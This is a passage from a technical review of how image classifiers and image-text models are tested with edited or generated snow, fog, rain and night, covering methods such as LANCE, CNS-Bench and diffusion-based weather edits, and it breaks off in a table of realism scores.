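Repainting grass lowered the ImageNet VGG network's accuracy by 25 points on "croquet ball" and had no effect on "collie". The network evidently used the lawn to recognise croquet balls. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so a 25-point drop means at most a dozen photographs changed from right to wrong, although the researchers tested each one in several styles. The label "groom" also depended on a dress, "race car" on the road, and "tench", a fish, on a person, presumably the angler holding it.

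Networks of similar accuracy can rely on different cues. Repainting trees lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30 points but lowered VGG's by less than 5, even though their overall accuracies were 75.8% and 73.7%.

An average over styles mixes two effects. Any new texture removes the evidence that ordinary grass or leaves supplied, and a particular texture may also add evidence for a wrong label. Comparing styles helps to separate these effects. On "damselfly", repainting plants in a floral style lowered accuracy by 15 points more than repainting them as snow, so the floral pattern itself, not the loss of the leaves, caused much of the drop. Across concepts, graffiti and autumn colours generally lowered accuracy more than wood or metal.

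In a few examples where snow replaced grass, the VGG network relabelled a border collie as a Cardigan corgi, a kit fox as a red fox, a megalith as a breakwater and a croquet ball as an acorn. None of these labels has anything to do with winter, which suggests that losing the grass mattered more than gaining the snow. But the examples are only illustrations, and ImageNet has few wintry labels. Places365 has many, including "snowfield", "ski slope" and "ski resort", so the same edit could have a different effect on a scene classifier.

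### What the pipeline found on Places365

For Places365, Santurkar and colleagues trained a VGG network and a small ResNet with 18 layers, which reached 54.0% and 54.2% accuracy on unedited photographs. They published the sensitivity results as charts, whose scales give only the rough size of the largest drops:

| Part of the picture repainted | Some of the scene categories tested | Largest drops, in points |
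|---|---|---|
| dress | dressing room, discotheque, clothing store | about 7 or less |
| signboard | motel, ticket booth | about 8 or less |
| desk | home office, conference room, computer room | about 10 |
| bed | nursery, hotel room, youth hostel, bedroom | about 20 or less |
| aircraft | airfield, runway, heliport | 20 to 25 |

The figures for desks and aircraft are for the most damaging style, while the others are averages over styles, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, aircraft clearly matter a lot to labels such as "airfield". Beds had less effect on "bedroom" and "dorm room" than on "hotel room", perhaps because a bedroom contains many other clues to its label.

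The researchers also listed the concepts that matter most to each category they examined. For the ResNet's "heliport" label, aircraft and sky came first, and the list also included clouds and mountains. Dogs mattered most for "veterinarian's office", and walls and beds for "hotel room". For "gift shop", no concept accounted for a drop of much more than 10 points, so the evidence for that label was more spread out.

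The sky result is the most relevant to bad weather, since fog and darkness both change the sky completely. A heliport classifier that relies on a normal sky could well fail at night. But the charted drop is an average over skies repainted with unrealistic textures such as wood, gravel and graffiti, and a grey or black sky may have a smaller effect.

Snow was one of the eight styles tested on Places365. The charts that separate the styles cover aircraft, desks and blankets, so they show how a snow-textured desk affects "home office" but not how a snow-covered road affects "street". The method could be used to measure the effect of snow on outdoor scenes with little extra work. Researchers would need to select outdoor categories, leaving out those in which snow changes the correct label, such as "mountain". They would then repaint roads, grass and roofs as snow and record which labels replaced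 the correct ones. For their repair experiments, Santurkar and colleagues similarly removed by hand cases in which the repainted concept was essential to the label.

### LANCE: changing one phrase of a caption

Style transfer changes the texture of a region but can't convincingly add mist between buildings or turn day into night. Diffusion models, which generate images from a text description by removing noise in steps, can make much broader changes. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one to test ImageNet classifiers automatically, with edits written in ordinary language.

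A captioning model first describes the photograph, for instance as a man walking a dog. A language model then changes one part of the caption. Prabhu and colleagues had trained it on about 600 sample edits of five types:

- the subject (a different person or animal);
- the object (a horse instead of a dog);
- the background, which includes the weather;
- an adjective, such as a colour;
- the kind of image, such as a painting instead of a photograph.

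The software discards an edit if the new words are too close in meaning to the correct label because, for example, changing "dog" to "cat" would make the label wrong. It also discards edits that barely change the caption's meaning.

The diffusion model must then redraw the photograph to match the new caption. If it simply started from random noise, it would produce a different man on a different street. The software therefore runs the process backwards, from the photograph to noise, to find a starting point from which the model can regenerate the same photograph. Small errors build up on the way back, because the model exaggerates the difference between what it would draw with the caption and with an empty one. To correct this, the software adjusts the numbers that represent the empty caption, $\varnothing_k$, at every step $k$:

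$$\min_{\varnothing_k}\ \lVert z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat z_k, \varnothing_k, c)\rVert^2$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ is the state recorded on the way to noise, $\hat z_k$ is the current state on the way back, $c$ is the caption, and $S_{k-1}$ performs one denoising step. The adjustment keeps the return path close to the recorded one.

With the edited caption, the software follows the same path but copies part of the model's internal layout information from the original image. This keeps objects in place. The right amount to copy depends on the edit, and Prabhu and colleagues note that a new background or new weather needs less copying than a small change. The software tries several amounts and checks the results by comparing CLIP's lists of numbers for the images, $E_I$, and for the captions, $E_T$:

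$$\cos\theta = \frac{(E_I(x')-E_I(x))\cdot(E_T(c')-E_T(c))}{\lVert E_I(x')-E_I(x)\rVert\ \lVert E_T(c')-E_T(c)\rVert}$$

A high value means the image changed in the same direction as the caption, for example towards "misty". The software drops images that fail this check or match the old caption better than the new one.

### How much accuracy fell

Prabhu and colleagues started with 750 ImageNet photographs from 15 classes, such as dog sled, ski, howler monkey and seat belt, and produced 781 edited versions. They chose these classes because ImageNet models are known to rely heavily on the surroundings to recognize them, so the results probably overstate the effect on ImageNet as a whole.

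They also ran each photograph through the diffusion model without editing it. For another comparison, they replaced a random word in the caption instead of making one of the five planned types of edit. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original | Regenerated, no edit | Random word changed | Planned edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
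| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

The planned edits lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while regeneration alone changed it by less than half a point. Being redrawn by a diffusion model therefore doesn't explain the drop on its own. This comparison is weaker evidence for weather edits, which copy less of the original and so let the model change more besides the weather.

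The drops are also uncertain by about 4 points either way because each set is a sample of about 750 images, although all four models changed in the same direction. Some photographs had several edited versions and others had none, so the two sets differ in their mix of classes. "Swimming cap", for example, had many edited versions, and the models misclassified them unusually often. Comparing each edited image with its own original, as in the 400-street example, would remove this difference in class mix.

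Some edits also made the label wrong. Prabhu and colleagues showed 50 edited images to 15 people, who judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer showed the object, a perfect classifier would also lose 5 points, about as much as ResNet-50 lost. Fifty images are too few to estimate the percentage precisely, but label errors could account for a substantial part of the measured drop.

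### Background and weather edits

Prabhu and colleagues did not report the drop in accuracy for each type of edit. They reported the average change in the model's confidence in the correct label:

$$\Delta p = \lvert\, p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid x')\,\rvert$$

Background edits changed confidence in the correct label most, followed by changes to the kind of image, such as from photograph to painting. ResNet-50 was the most sensitive of the four models. The formula ignores whether an edit raises or lowers confidence in the correct label, so a high value does not necessarily mean more errors.

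The "background" category also includes both location and weather. The researchers produced examples of background edits with two instructions, one asking for a new location and the other for different weather, and combined the results. Moving a dog from a road to a beach therefore counts as the same type of edit as adding rain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of weather from the effect of a new location, which may well be larger.

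In one published example involving weather, ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled after an edit made the scene misty. Prabhu and colleagues warn that such cases are only observations about single images, and that showing a systematic weakness would require looking at many images of the class.

One method groups similar text edits and picks out the groups that change a model's confidence most. It showed, for example, that ResNet-50's confidence in "howler monkey" depended strongly on the colour of the background, and that its confidence in "dog sled" fell when the dogs were of another breed. Applying the method separately to mist, rain and snow could show which labels each affects.

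The 15 people also rated whether each edit had worked. Background edits scored lowest, averaging 3.3 out of 5, because the diffusion model sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture. If the model fails to add mist, the picture is easier to classify than a misty one would be, and the measured effect of mist will be too small. Failed edits and wrong labels therefore bias the result in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

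### The average edit and the worst edit

LANCE measures accuracy over all the edits that pass its filters. Other researchers search for an edit that makes the classifier fail. If $E$ is a set of possible edits and $x_e$ is photograph $x$ after edit $e$, the two error measures for one photograph are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\mathbb{1}[f(x_e)\neq y], \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{e\in E}\ \mathbb{1}[f(x_e)\neq y]$$

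The average is the share of edits that cause an error, while the worst case is 1 if any edit does. Suppose a street photograph has ten snowy versions and the classifier has a 10% chance of mislabelling each. The average error is 10%. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one version causes an error is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and with a hundred versions it is almost 100%. Real failures are not independent, because similar snowfalls cause similar errors, but a wider search still tends to find more errors.

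A high worst-case error therefore means that the tested range includes conditions in which the classifier fails, not that it will fail often in winter. The examples can suggest what to look for in real photographs. A search that finds no errors is more informative, because a classifier that gives the same label throughout a thorough search is probably reliable within the range searched.

### Errors hidden in an image generator

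Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, tested a classifier on pictures from an image generator trained on ImageNet. Small changes to the generator's internal values alter a picture in ways a person can describe, such as the shape of a mountain, the colour of fur or the weather. For each picture, the researchers chose a wrong label at random and looked for a small change to these values that would make the classifier output that label.

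They succeeded for more than 80% of the pictures with each of the four classifiers they tested. A person who did not know the purpose of the study checked the pictures, and the researchers excluded those that no longer showed the original class. In one example, a classifier labelled a volcano "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted, the slope flattened and a rock appeared in the foreground. Darkness may have contributed to this error, but the example doesn't show how much because four things changed at once.

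The paper also compares changes to different parts of the generator. The early layers mainly control shapes and settings, and the late layers control fine texture. The table shows the average size of the change needed to cause an error, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Classifier | Shapes and settings | Fine texture |
|---|---|---|
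| standard ResNet-50 | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, a more accurate network | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 trained against adversarial noise, version 1 | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50 trained against adversarial noise, version 2 | 29 | 102 |

Training ResNet-50 against adversarial noise made it much harder to mislead with texture, but about three times easier to mislead with changes of shape and setting. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these networks learned to ignore texture and depend on unreliable large-scale cues instead. Protection against pixel noise may therefore not help with a snow-covered street, where the whole setting changes.

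### The thinnest fog that changes a label

A search can also measure how much of one condition a classifier tolerates. Ozdag, Raj and colleagues, in *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations* (2019), added fog to Cityscapes photographs of German streets. Two side-by-side cameras took these photographs in pairs. The researchers used the pairs to estimate each object's distance, so that their fog hid distant objects more than near ones. They varied the fog's thickness and brightness and ran Inception, an ImageNet classifier, on each version. Among the versions that changed Inception's label, they kept the one closest to the clear photograph.

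They measured closeness by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{D}{\text{RMSE}}$$

where $D$ is the maximum pixel value and RMSE is the typical difference between the two pictures. The successful fogs had values from 8.6 to 21.4, so the typical pixel changed by between 9% and 37% of the full range. This is plainly visible fog, unlike the faint patterns of adversarial noise.

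The paper lists 62 photographs that Inception first labelled as cars, traffic lights or bikes and then labelled differently. By a count of the list, about a third of the new labels relate to water, including seven fountains, five bubbles and four aircraft carriers. The network may confuse pale haze with spray or open water, much as the Places365 network that Kosmala and colleagues studied mistook fog for snow. If so, fog can add evidence for a wrong label as well as hide evidence for the right one.

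However, the list leaves out the photographs whose label did not change, so it gives no error rate. Some of the new labels may not be errors. Nine are "parking meter" and one is "mailbox", and a city street may well contain both. When a photograph shows a car, a traffic light and a parking meter, a change from one of these labels to another does not prove that the classifier failed.

### Searching for the worst rain

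A similar approach still works on recent image-text models. In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added simulated rain and uneven lighting to 300 COCO photographs of 30 kinds of object. For each photograph, they searched for a combination of the two that would change CLIP's label, and used automatic measures of image similarity to limit how much the photograph changed. They compared the results with those of an earlier search that changed only the lighting. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four versions of CLIP.

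| Version of CLIP | Unaltered | Worst lighting found | Worst rain and lighting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97 | 46 | 35 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98 | 64 | 42 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98 | 84 | 58 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93 | 51 | 54 |

The largest model, EVA-CLIP, held up best but still lost 40 points. When Hu and colleagues left out the detailed rain streaks, the losses fell from 39–62 points to 12–20. When they left out the lighting changes instead, the losses were 27–45 points, so the streaks caused more of the errors than the lighting did.

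They also used the altered photographs to test models that answer questions about images. One of these, LLaVA-1.6, fell from 64% to 37% accuracy, although the search had not targeted it. LLaVA-1.6 uses the same image network as OpenAI CLIP, so this result does not show that the rain would mislead every model.

The first stage of their method, which fixed the rain pattern and searched only over its strength, gives the most useful comparison for ordinary weather. It caused Meta-CLIP to misclassify at most 12.7% of the photographs, whereas the full search lowered the model's accuracy by 56 points. Most of that drop thus came from fitting the streaks and lighting to each photograph, which real rain does not do. Because the first stage searched for the most harmful strength, the average error in this kind of rain may be lower than 12.7%.

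### Current image editors

The diffusion model in LANCE dates from 2022, and newer editors follow written instructions. A user can ask for snow on the ground in a street photograph without captioning or segmenting the image. Researchers have begun to use these editors in tests, but mostly on general image-text models rather than scene classifiers.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes tests with images that Google's Gemini edited to contradict what a model would have learned in training, such as by giving an animal an unusual number of legs or a road sign an unusual shape. Gemini also redrew the ordinary images without changing the facts that determine the answer. Both sets had the same machine-made look, so a difference in accuracy was more likely to come from the changed legs or shape. A weather test needs the same control, with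 a street edited to add snow compared to a redrawn clear version.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses image edits to check a model's explanations. The model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. An editor then changes the things the explanation mentions, and the researchers compare the new answer with the old one. If a model said it chose "street" because of the parked cars, the editor would remove the cars and the researchers would check whether the label changed. This method can't test a standard Places365 classifier, which outputs scores without explanations. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) uses edited images to test segmentation networks.

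*FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), which introduced a newer editor of the same name, reports that the editor still occasionally ignores part of an instruction and that many edits in a row can leave visible flaws. It would therefore be safer to make the snowy, foggy and night versions of a street each from the original photograph than to turn the snowy version into a foggy one.

*SafetyPairs* (2025) deals with ignored instructions by checking every edited image automatically. The study is about images that are safe or unsafe to show, but its method would work equally well for weather. A language model writes about five yes-or-no questions for each edit, covering what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited image, and the researchers keep the image only if all the answers are as expected. For a snowy street, the questions might be whether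 snow covers the road, whether the same shops are there, and whether any ski lifts have appeared.

None of these studies measures how a Places365 classifier responds to snow, fog or darkness, but together they supply most of what such a test would need. The 400 photographs in the invented example would come from a few outdoor categories of the Places365 validation set. An editor would redraw each one four times, once without changes and once each for snow, fog and night. That makes 1,600 images, few enough for people to check every label.

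## Generating snow and fog in increasing amounts

LANCE and the newer image editors start from an existing photograph. A diffusion model can also generate a picture from a short text, such as "a photo of a school bus in the snow", so researchers can produce hundreds of pictures of snowy school buses without finding photographs of them. The text supplies the correct label, and the same text without "in the snow" is used to generate the pictures for comparison.

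Two studies from 2023 tested classifiers with conditions that were either present or absent. A later benchmark, CNS-Bench, adds snow or fog in steps to measure how much a classifier tolerates. All three use ImageNet classes, so their results apply to objects, not scenes.

### Plates on grass

For a fair comparison, the generated pictures should resemble the classifier's training data in everything except the condition, but ordinary prompts often don't achieve this. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, for photos of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but almost all the generated plates were empty, and the missing food reduced accuracy much more than the grass did. When the researchers generated plates that looked like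 ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. Removing the food lowered accuracy to 6%.

The researchers used textual inversion to make the generated images resemble those in ImageNet. A diffusion model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. Textual inversion keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a new list, in effect a new word, that best describes the training images of one class. They learned a word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and used it in the prompt in place of the class's ordinary name.

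They then used CLIP to discard pictures that did not match the class or the condition. The share that remained gives a rough idea of how reliably the generator drew each condition, although the researchers set the threshold for each one by eye:

| Condition | Pictures kept |
|---|---|
| none | 92.6% |
| bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| snow | 73.2% |
| dusk | 61.9% |
| night | 61.1% |
| fog | 59.3% |
| rain | 48.3% |

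The filter may also have removed some valid but difficult pictures, such as one of a dog barely visible in fog. If so, tests on the remaining pictures underestimate the errors that fog causes.

Vendrow and colleagues tested a range of ImageNet models on 23 conditions. For each condition, they plotted each model's accuracy in that condition against its accuracy on plain generated pictures and fitted a straight line. A slope of 0.5 would mean that a model 10 points better on plain pictures is typically 5 points better in that condition. The slopes were lower for changes of lighting, such as dusk, than for changes of background, such as grass, so higher accuracy on plain pictures carried over less to unusual lighting.

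### An orange minivan in a snowy forest

Snow may cause an error only in combination with other properties of a picture. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) searches for such combinations with a method called PromptAttack. It fills in a template for a picture of a minivan with a viewpoint, size, colour, type of weather and background. Each property also has a neutral option that leaves the choice to the image generator. The options allow 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 combinations. The researchers tested 1,230 of them, chosen so that every combination of values for any three properties appeared at least once, and generated 16 pictures of each.

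Metzen and colleagues ran five ImageNet classifiers on the pictures. For every classifier, the combination of properties that most raised the score for "snowplow" included snow. For three of the five, it was the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16 labelled 25% of such pictures "snowplow", and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 labelled 30% (300 of 1,000) that way. Changing only one property, such as the colour or the weather, did not mislead ViT-B/16, so a test that changes only the snow would miss this error. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in front of snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view hides whether there is a plow at the front. Each cue presumably raises the "snowplow" score a little, and the label changes only when the cues are combined.

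Fog contributed to a different mistake, in which classifiers labeled a minivan as a "moving van". For both vision transformers in the test, the combination that most strongly produced this error was a large yellow minivan seen from behind in a foggy field or garden.

ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% of the orange minivans "snowplow", so most of the pictures must still have looked like minivans. The researchers also picked out 16 real photographs that matched the description. ConvNeXt-B labelled 6 of these "snowplow", and VGG16 labelled 8. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are too few to estimate an error rate, but 6 out of 16 is far more than 1%, so a classifier that does well on generated snow may still fail on real snow.

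### An adapter that adds snow by degrees

Real snow ranges from a dusting to a cover that hides almost everything. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which each picture appears at several strengths of the same condition.

They started with learned class words like those of Vendrow and colleagues. On a sample of 100 classes, these words lowered the Fréchet distance between the generated pictures and ImageNet to 27.1, from 33.8 with ordinary prompts. ResNet-50's accuracy on the pictures rose from 68% to 74%. The pictures still don't match ImageNet perfectly.

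Adding "in heavy snow" to the prompt gives no intermediate amounts of snow, and it often changes the layout of the picture, even if the generator starts from the same random noise. The researchers also tried moving gradually from the numbers that represent the prompt without the condition to those that represent the prompt with it. This worked for some classes, but for others the pictures became unrealistic, or the snow or fog did not increase steadily.

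They therefore trained small add-ons to the generator, called LoRA adapters (short for low-rank adaptation). If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the change stored in the adapter, the weights in use are

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\cdot\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

When $s=0$, the generator is unchanged, and a larger $s$ adds more of the condition. "Low-rank" describes how the adapter saves space. A 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights has a million entries, but an adapter could store its change to that table as the product of a 1,000 by 4 table and a 4 by 1,000 table, which together have 8,000 entries.

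Training sets the adapter so that the generator moves towards snow even when the prompt doesn't mention it. If $c$ is the text "school bus" and $c_+$ is "school bus in heavy snow", the goal is

$$p_{\theta^*}(X\mid c)\ \propto\ p_\theta(X\mid c)\cdot p_\theta(X\mid c_+)^{\eta}$$

where $X$ is a picture and $\eta$ is a fixed number that sets the weight of the second term. The adapted generator should favour pictures that are likely under both texts. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for every pair of class and condition, because snow settles differently on a bus and on a dog. That made 1,400 adapters and took about 2,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

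The generator turns noise into a picture in 100 steps. The early steps mostly determine the layout, and the later ones fill in surfaces and details. The researchers switch the adapter on only for the last 75 steps. All versions of a picture start from the same noise and go through the same first 25 steps, so the bus stays in roughly the same place while the snow around it increases. If the adapter were on from the start, heavy snow could produce a different bus at a different angle, and a wrong label might then have nothing to do with snow.

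### One picture at five severities

The benchmark uses five severities, from $s=0.5$ to $s=2.5$, plus the plain picture at $s=0$. Here is how one picture of a pickup truck might fare, with invented descriptions and shares:

| $s$ | Picture | Share, "pickup" | Share, "snowplow" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | truck on a dry road | 0.80 | 0.04 | pickup |
| 0.5 | almost no change | 0.78 | 0.05 | pickup |
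| 1.0 | thin snow on the verge | 0.71 | 0.11 | pickup |
| 1.5 | white road, snow on the bonnet | 0.53 | 0.29 | pickup |
| 2.0 | deep snow, flakes in the air | 0.37 | 0.46 | snowplow |
| 2.5 | truck half covered | 0.21 | 0.60 | snowplow |

The failure point is the lowest strength at which the classifier $f$ gives a label other than the correct class $c$:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}$$

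The failure point in this example is 2.0. Another classifier might fail at 1.0. Testing both on a single snowy picture at $s=2.5$ would give one error for each and not reveal this difference. By counting how many pictures have their failure point at each strength, the researchers can see whether errors build up gradually or mostly begin at the same strength.

Severity has different meanings in different fields, according to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026). In research on image quality it reflects what people notice, and in physical models of fog it depends on distance, density or visibility. In CNS-Bench the severity $s$ is a multiplier on an adapter and, like the severities in ImageNet-C, is not a physical measurement. Its effect varies from picture to picture. People could clearly identify the condition in 24% of pictures at $s=1$, 49% at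 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. When Dünkel and colleagues raised $s$ by half a step, the picture's match to the condition, as measured by CLIP, improved in only 73% of cases. Good accuracy at $s=1$ is weak evidence that a classifier copes with light snow, because most pictures at that setting show no obvious snow.

### Removing pictures that no longer show the object

A strong adapter can hide or distort an object until the label no longer fits. The researchers checked about 18,000 pictures in heavy snow or cartoon style for this problem. They accepted the easy ones automatically, and 14 graduate students judged the other 2,700, with two checking each picture. At $s=1$, 98% of the pictures still clearly showed the right class, but at $s=2.5$ only 71% did. Without a filter to remove the rest, many of the classifier's apparent errors at high strengths would come from labels that no longer fit.

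The filter calculates four similarity scores for each picture. CLIP compares the picture with two texts, one naming only the class and the other naming the class and the condition. CLIP and DINOv2 also each compare the picture with its plain version. The filter drops the picture if at least two scores are too low.

| Filter | Wrong-class pictures removed | Good pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text comparison only | 90% | 36% |
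| all four scores | 88% | 12% |

The good pictures that a filter removes by mistake are mostly difficult ones, so removing many of them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. On pictures filtered with the four scores, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about as much as on pictures that people had approved. In a check of 300 pictures from the finished benchmark, people found three that did not show the class.

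The full set covered 100 classes, 14 conditions, 50 random starting points and 6 strengths, for a total of 420,000 pictures. The researchers kept 192,168 of them for the benchmark, in 32,028 series of six. They kept a series only if all six versions were valid, so if a truck vanished in the heaviest snow, they also left out the pictures of it in lighter snow. The remaining objects are probably easier than average to recognise in bad weather.

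### Results averaged over all 14 conditions

Six of the conditions are weather or airborne dust: heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The other eight are visual styles, such as cartoon, painting, graffiti and plush toy. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers, which chose among the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The table compares five designs of similar size, all trained on the labelled ImageNet photographs. DeiT3 is a vision transformer trained by a more modern method than ViT. VMamba is a state-space model, which processes the parts of an image in sequence and carries information from one to the next. The corruption errors are scaled so that AlexNet's is 100, as in ImageNet-C.

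| Classifier | Accuracy, $s=0$ | Accuracy, $s=2.5$ | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 73% | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 93% | 79% | 35.9 | 68.6 |
| ViT | 87% | 69% | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| DeiT3 | 91% | 79% | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| VMamba | 91% | 80% | 37.1 | 57.4 |

The researchers call VMamba the most robust design because it has the lowest relative error, meaning its accuracy falls least. But ConvNeXt has the lowest corruption error, so it makes the fewest mistakes overall. At the highest strength, ConvNeXt, DeiT3 and VMamba are within about a point of each other, a difference that would matter little when choosing between them.

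Larger models generally did better. The relative error was 74.7 for the smallest DeiT3, with 22 million weights, and 58.2 for the largest, with 632 million. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger models' higher accuracy on ordinary pictures. After they corrected for that accuracy, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

They also compared ways of pretraining the same ViT design before its final training on ImageNet labels. Without pretraining, its relative error was 92.6. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection, lowered it to 72.2. Three methods that pretrain on the ImageNet photographs without labels gave 73.2 (MAE), 66.9 (MoCo v3) and 63.6 (DINO). MoCo v3 and DINO therefore helped more than the extra labelled data, but MAE did not, so the results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that learning without labels helps more. The supplement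 also gives a figure of 67.6 for DINO, which makes its lead over MoCo v3 doubtful.

CLIP and DINOv2 have some of the lowest relative errors. The largest versions of CLIP lost only about 5 points of accuracy at $s=2.5$, and the large DINOv2 lost about 6. However, the filter used CLIP and DINOv2, so it may have removed pictures that are difficult for these models, which would make their scores too good.

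The plain pictures also poorly distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. ResNet-18 classified 90% of them correctly and ResNet-152 89%, compared with 71.5% and 81.7% on real ImageNet photographs. The 100 classes are somewhat easier than the full 1,000, but that alone is unlikely to eliminate a ten-point gap. The generated pictures probably lack some of the difficulties of real photographs that ResNet-152 handles better.

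### Gradual errors in snow, sudden errors in cartoons

Eight of the 14 conditions are styles, such as drawings and toys, so the averages reflect style more than weather. The supplement to *CNS-Bench* (2025) charts each condition separately for the five designs. Judging by the charts' scales, the largest drops in accuracy were roughly 10 to 15 points for snow, fog, rain, smog and dust, a little more for sandstorms, and about 30 points for pencil sketches and 40 for cartoons. The rankings also changed with the condition and its strength, so VMamba, which led on average, may not lead in fog. In the painting style, for example, ViT did better than the other designs at low strengths and worse at high ones.

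In snow, the failure points were spread over the range of strengths, so errors increased gradually. In the cartoon style, many pictures failed at about $s=1.5$. Dünkel and colleagues explain that snow mainly adds disturbance and covers parts of the object. How much it has to cover before the label changes depends on the picture. A truck seen from the side, for example, may stay recognisable at strengths that hide one seen from the front. The cartoon style changes the entire picture, and ImageNet has a label that fits the result, "comic book". As the pictures start to look like cartoons, the score for this label can overtake the score for the correct label in many of them at about the same strength.

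Places365 has many winter labels, so a scene classifier might switch to one of them for many outdoor scenes once the ground turns white. Its response to snow would then be more like ImageNet classifiers' response to cartoons. CNS-Bench can't test this because its classes are nearly all animals, food and objects, and the closest to a place is "volcano".

### Generated weather and real weather

To check how realistic their pictures were, Dünkel and colleagues used *OOD-CV*, a benchmark of real photographs of ten object classes, including some taken in bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on the benchmark's training photographs and generated new pictures of the same classes in snow, rain and fog. For this test they switched the adapters on for the last 85% of the generation steps and raised their strength to as much as 3.

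Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95% up to $s=1.5$ and began to fall at $s=2$, most steeply in fog. It remained higher than on the real photographs even at the greatest strengths:

| Real photographs | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| weather type unclear | 129 | 66.7% |

Fog has the lowest accuracy here too, but with 24 photographs the figure could be off by about 20 points either way. The researchers also used CLIP to sort the photographs by weather, but they looked over the results and found them sensible.

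Dünkel and colleagues think the real photographs are harder because they differ in more than the weather. Some are small, noisy or badly cropped, and some show only part of the object. If so, snow accounts for only part of the difference between 95% and 70%. That is plausible, but the generated weather may also be too mild, or the filter may have removed the most difficult pictures. Testing ResNet-50 on clear-weather photographs of the same quality as the snowy ones would help show how much image quality matters. If it got only 75% of them right, image quality would explain most of the gap, while a score close to 95% would suggest that snow was the main cause.

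### Inherited biases and the missing night

The generator learned what snow looks like from captioned web pictures, and it may also have learned what usually appears with snow. A snow adapter for jeeps might add pine trees or mountains along with the snow, and the classifier might react to those. Training a separate adapter for each class doesn't solve this problem, since an adapter can also learn the surroundings in which that class usually appears in snow. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that, because of such additions, they can't always attribute a failure to the named condition. They add that the filter's models may introduce their own biases, and that classifiers may respond differently to generated pictures than to real ones.

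CNS-Bench has no night condition. Vendrow and colleagues generated pictures at dusk and at night, but only with the condition present or absent. An adapter for darkness would probably be harder to build than one for snow. Early steps in a diffusion model tend to fix the layout and the large areas of light and dark, so an adapter that starts after step 25 may be too late to turn a bright sky black. Starting it earlier would make a convincing night easier to produce, but would also make the buildings more likely to move.

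## When an edited image is a fair test

An edited photograph is a fair test of snow only if the snow looks real, the rest of the scene stays the same, and the original label still fits. The filters in LANCE and CNS-Bench automatically check some of these conditions, but neither compares the edited weather with photographs of real weather.

### How real the weather looks

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of adding fog, rain, snow and night to the same 40 clear-day pictures from ACDC, the set of Swiss road photographs. Two of the methods, imgaug and albumentations, are libraries of fixed routines much like those in ImageNet-C. The other four are generative editors, which all received the same written instructions. For snow, the instructions were to add falling flakes and snow on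 horizontal surfaces, and to leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) served as a jury. Each compared the edited picture with the original and accepted it only if the condition looked real and the rest of the scene was preserved. The jury also judged 40 real ACDC photographs of each condition. The table gives the percentage of judgements that were favourable. The figure for imgaug's snow is calculated from its number of rejections.

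| Method | Fog | Snow | Night | All four, with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 97.5 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.4 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 91.6 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
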